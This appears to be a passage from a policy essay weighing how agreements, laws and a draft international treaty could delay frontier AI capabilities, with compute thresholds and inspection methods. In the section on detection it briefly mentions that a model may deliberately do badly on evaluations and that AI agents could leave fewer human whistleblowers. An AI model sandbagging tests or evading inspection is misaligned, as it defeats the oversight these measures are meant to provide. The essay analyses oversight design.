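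An agreement among American developers could delay a capability by two months to a year. Since o1, another closed developer has typically matched a new top score in 3.4 months, and sometimes in a few weeks. Joint restraint would probably delay a capability longer than one company's restraint, but extending the limit beyond a year would add little further delay.

An agreement to slow down, like an agreement to stop, can delay a capability only until a developer outside the agreement reaches it. Suppose the members would reach a capability in 12 months but agree to work at half speed, which moves the date to month 24. A Chinese developer six months behind would still reach it in month 18 if it kept its pace. The delay is six months, the same as if the members had stopped completely and the Chinese developer had kept its pace.

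American members also have to worry about American companies outside the accord. Microsoft and Amazon are not among its six signatories, and Amazon published the open-weight model Ergo two days before the government announced the deadlines. Ergo was about six months behind the frontier, so Amazon would not have shortened a six-month limit by much. A single frontier developer that refused to join would shorten it far more. If OpenAI alone had stayed outside an agreement to restrict hacking ability in April, the public would still have had GPT-5.5 after 16 days.

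## Laws, treaties and checks on compliance

A law binds even developers that would refuse to join an agreement. For example, a US law restricting models with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview would have covered OpenAI as well as Anthropic. It would also have avoided most of the antitrust risk of a joint pause, because the developers would have been obeying a statute rather than conspiring with each other.

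A law can also meet some of the conditions developers set for their own restraint. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. A month later, Dario Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. A national law can meet the condition about companies, but only a treaty can meet the one about countries.

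How long a law delays a capability depends on what it requires. Some laws require developers to test their models and disclose the results, but let them release the models afterwards. Others forbid a capability or let officials block it. As of December 2026, the main frontier AI laws mostly require testing and disclosure, though European and Chinese regulators can also keep a model off their own markets.

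### Laws that require testing and disclosure

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure computation. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce severe risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable, but they set the criteria for acceptable risk themselves.

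In August 2026, the EU gained powers to inspect models, restrict their access to its market and fine their developers, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). These powers mainly cover models that companies offer in Europe. If the EU kept a model off its market, people elsewhere could still buy it, and the developer could still use it for research.

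California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version the legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban.

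China has no general AI law, although one has been on the government's agenda since 2023. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many kinds of generative AI service to the Chinese public. The assessment focuses on political and other forbidden content. The export approvals the commerce ministry proposed in October 2026 could become a stronger control on frontier models.

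| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Kind | Can officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with enforcement powers since August | Testing and disclosure | Yes, on the European market |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, in use since 2025 | Testing and disclosure | No, but signatories promise to stop if they judge the risk unacceptable |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Mostly disclosure | No |
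| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Mostly disclosure | No |
| China's generative AI rules | In force since August 2023 | Assessment and registration | Yes, for services to the Chinese public |

Congress has considered federal testing too. A 2025 bill, summarised in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models and fine developers at least $1 million a day if they did not comply. The department would then report on behaviour such as scheming, self-replication and automated AI development, according to the text on Congress.wiki. Another bill, from July 2026, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their models.

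OpenAI proposed its own federal framework in June 2026. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the framework's central test has little force, because developers would have to submit each frontier model to CAISI before release, but CAISI could not block the release, and developers could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

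OpenAI also wanted the federal framework to replace state laws. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Khan warns that if Congress does this before CAISI has working tests, California's law will be gone with nothing to replace it.

Testing rules can slightly delay a capability's public release. If every American developer had to give a regulator 30 days to test each finished model, the public would get each new capability up to 30 days later, unless a foreign company released it first. The developer would still have the capability on the same date. Disclosure can help rivals develop a capability sooner by showing them what is possible. Khan suggests that developers also file an unredacted version of their disclosures confidentially with a regulator, who could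 check what they left out. The public version could then reveal less to competitors.

### Bills that would forbid a capability

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and released its text on 23 September. Superintelligence usually means AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental work. The bill would ban it permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that violators could face up to 20 years in prison and that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported that UK legislators have also proposed a ban.

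The definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, issued with the announcement, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". According to Cappelletti, the bill itself covers systems that exceed human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A model that equalled a competent professional at most office work would meet the first definition but perhaps not the second. A model can also outdo every mathematician at proofs and still make mistakes a child would not, but neither definition specifies which people to compare it with or how many tasks it may fail.

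The bill would also ban systems short of superintelligence if they have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and one that concerns getting round restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also reports helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and a system's modifying its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, even inside a company.

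A developer could test for some of these traits more easily than others. AISI already uses simulated networks to measure hacking, though the law would need to limit how many steps of an attack a model may complete. Testers can measure help with weapons by comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't. Deception is much harder to define, because almost any fluent model can deceive somebody if a user tells it to play a part. Self-modification might include an agent editing its own saved instructions, which is an ordinary feature of coding tools.

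The bill more clearly covers the best current models. Its sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, concludes that it would outlaw the frontier models companies already use. If the aim is to stop frontier development, as supporters could reply, the bill works as a general halt and has little need for a list of traits. The list creates the most uncertainty for those further from the frontier, such as a university that has downloaded an open-weight model. They could face prosecution for reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, and US courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

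In November, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. No text was public by mid-November. When asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill, which uses the term once without defining it. Khan notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement.

Such a ban would be hard to apply, as the evidence that prompted debate about it shows. On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If that is right, AI raised the rate of progress by more than 50%. The developer would still have to guess whether a court would call this "greatly" accelerating research. It would also need to know how fast its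 researchers would have worked without AI, which nobody can observe.

Congress could write a clearer rule, such as one forbidding AI agents from starting a large training run without a person's approval. Inspectors could check the records, but a company could comply by having someone approve whatever the agents proposed. A rule that is easy to apply may therefore leave much of the danger unaddressed.

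### Why computing power is easier to police

Regulators can count chips and measure the electricity they use, but they can't detect a capability until somebody tests for it. A capability may emerge from general training, as reasoning without written steps seems to have done, so a developer can break a ban on it without meaning to and discover this only when the model is finished.

Someone can also add a capability later, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3 by training an existing base model further. Users can extend a model with software tools. If a company uses a model only for its own research, no customer will see what it can do.

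Some proposals therefore restrict the inputs to AI development. The bluntest is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI's dangers. Developers could still train models in existing data centres, so the bill would somewhat slow all new capabilities without stopping any particular one.

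### A draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much more detailed scheme, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes postponing superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first executive council. Other countries that joined would receive security and access to AI infrastructure, and the coalition could impose sanctions on those that refused.

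Scher and colleagues use a version of the delay calculation to explain why so many members are needed. They estimate that if only the US halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also stopped but other countries did not, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Only a worldwide limit could produce a longer delay.

The treaty would set two thresholds for the computation used to train a model. Below 10²² FLOP, developers would need no permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would need approval and monitoring. Training would be illegal above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would forbid anyone to train another model on that scale, but people could keep using R1 and other existing models.

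Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, outside a monitored site. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is a reasonable rate for training, the time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP is

10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years. The same chips would reach the lower threshold in 18 days.

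This protection would weaken if researchers kept finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need about 1.2 × 10²² (10²⁴/3⁴) in four years, and 16 chips could train it in 22 days. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the invention of the Transformer cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress.

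The treaty would therefore also require countries to forbid research that makes general AI more capable or that would help someone evade the treaty's checks. They would allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and compare the proposed limits with existing ones on nuclear and chemical weapons research.

They also list the treaty's drawbacks. The world would give up beneficial AI capabilities, the United States would lose its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections could leak secrets, and some governments might abuse their new powers. The coalition would lift the limits only under conditions such as a record of solving AI safety problems over several years.

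Events in 2026 may have made the draft treaty too weak by its own reasoning. The draft calls for a halt before AI can do much of the work of AI research, because afterwards governments would need to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. AI now does a growing share of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, so a treaty signed today would probably need more intrusive checks than the draft describes.

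### What inspectors could detect

Chip tracking can reveal large undeclared data centres. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so governments could track new chips from the factory. To find older chips, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, electricity data and surprise inspections. Electricity use reveals only the larger sites. A thousand H100s and their cooling draw roughly 1.4 megawatts, about as much as 1,200 American homes, and could be hidden in an ordinary data centre. At the rate assumed above, the thousand chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days.

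Once governments have found a site, inspectors can check whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one. They would need continuous physical access at first. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later do some of this checking. Reinforcement learning makes the two uses harder to tell apart, because a model in training spends much of its time writing answers, just as it does for customers.

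Of these methods, only evaluations directly detect a capability. But testers can evaluate only the models they receive, and may underestimate a model if they give it poor tools or it deliberately does badly. To delay a capability's first arrival, testers would have to spot a warning sign during training, but Scher and colleagues say the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will develop.

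Whistleblowers can report things that leave no trace in chip records, such as forbidden research on better algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could also interview many of them. If a secret project employs 200 people, each with an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that nobody does is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 20 employees, it is about 82%. A developer that replaces researchers with AI agents would therefore have fewer people who might expose it. Whistleblowers are also less likely to come forward where they risk prison.

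These methods work best together. For instance, chip tracking would probably miss a small site, but an employee could reveal its address, and inspectors could then examine the machines.

None of the methods can stop a country that breaks the treaty openly. The coalition would respond with diplomacy and sanctions, and then with unspecified measures to disrupt the work. It might have little time to act, because the treaty lets countries keep their chips. A country with a million H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in about three days. Scher and colleagues say a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, but their treaty doesn't require this because they wanted to keep the benefits of existing AI.

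### Objections and replies

Opponents of a national ban worry most about China. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was open to a temporary pause and wanted an AI agency, but opposed a permanent, unilateral ban. Once a Chinese company had caught up, American law would not reach the leading developer.

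MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* agrees that restraining American developers is not enough, but argues that domestic regulation could be a foundation for international coordination. A government that can inspect and stop its own companies has something to offer in a negotiation. The Sanders–Casar bill would also direct the new department to pursue international agreements. But in September, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. Congress could avoid a unilateral halt by passing a limit that takes effect only when China adopts an equivalent one, but this would delay nothing until China acted.

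A treaty also offers little protection against abilities that open-weight models already have, because people have already downloaded those models. Criminals could keep using GLM-5.3, and a few unmonitored chips would be enough to train smaller open models in new skills. The treaty could still delay the much more capable systems it aims to prevent, which nobody has published yet.

The lost benefits could be very large. Scher and colleagues would keep existing models and allow specialised ones, but specialised models might not replace general ones, which also do valuable scientific work. Suppose better AI would save a million lives a year. A ten-year halt would then mean ten million lives lost, or 0.125% of a world population of eight billion. Counting only people alive today, the halt would save more lives than were lost if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than 0.125 percentage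 points. If AI could instead prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths a year, the halt would have to cut the risk by more than 7.5 points. People who disagree about the treaty often disagree about how much good AI would do or how much danger a halt would remove.

A treaty could also concentrate power. Governments would track chips, monitor training and question researchers, and two countries would control the executive council at first. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse this system, and suggest narrow legal powers, shared control between countries and public reporting as safeguards. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give one to ten people unrivalled power. This argument is strongest if superintelligence is close, because otherwise people could live under surveillance for decades before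 anyone was able to build one.
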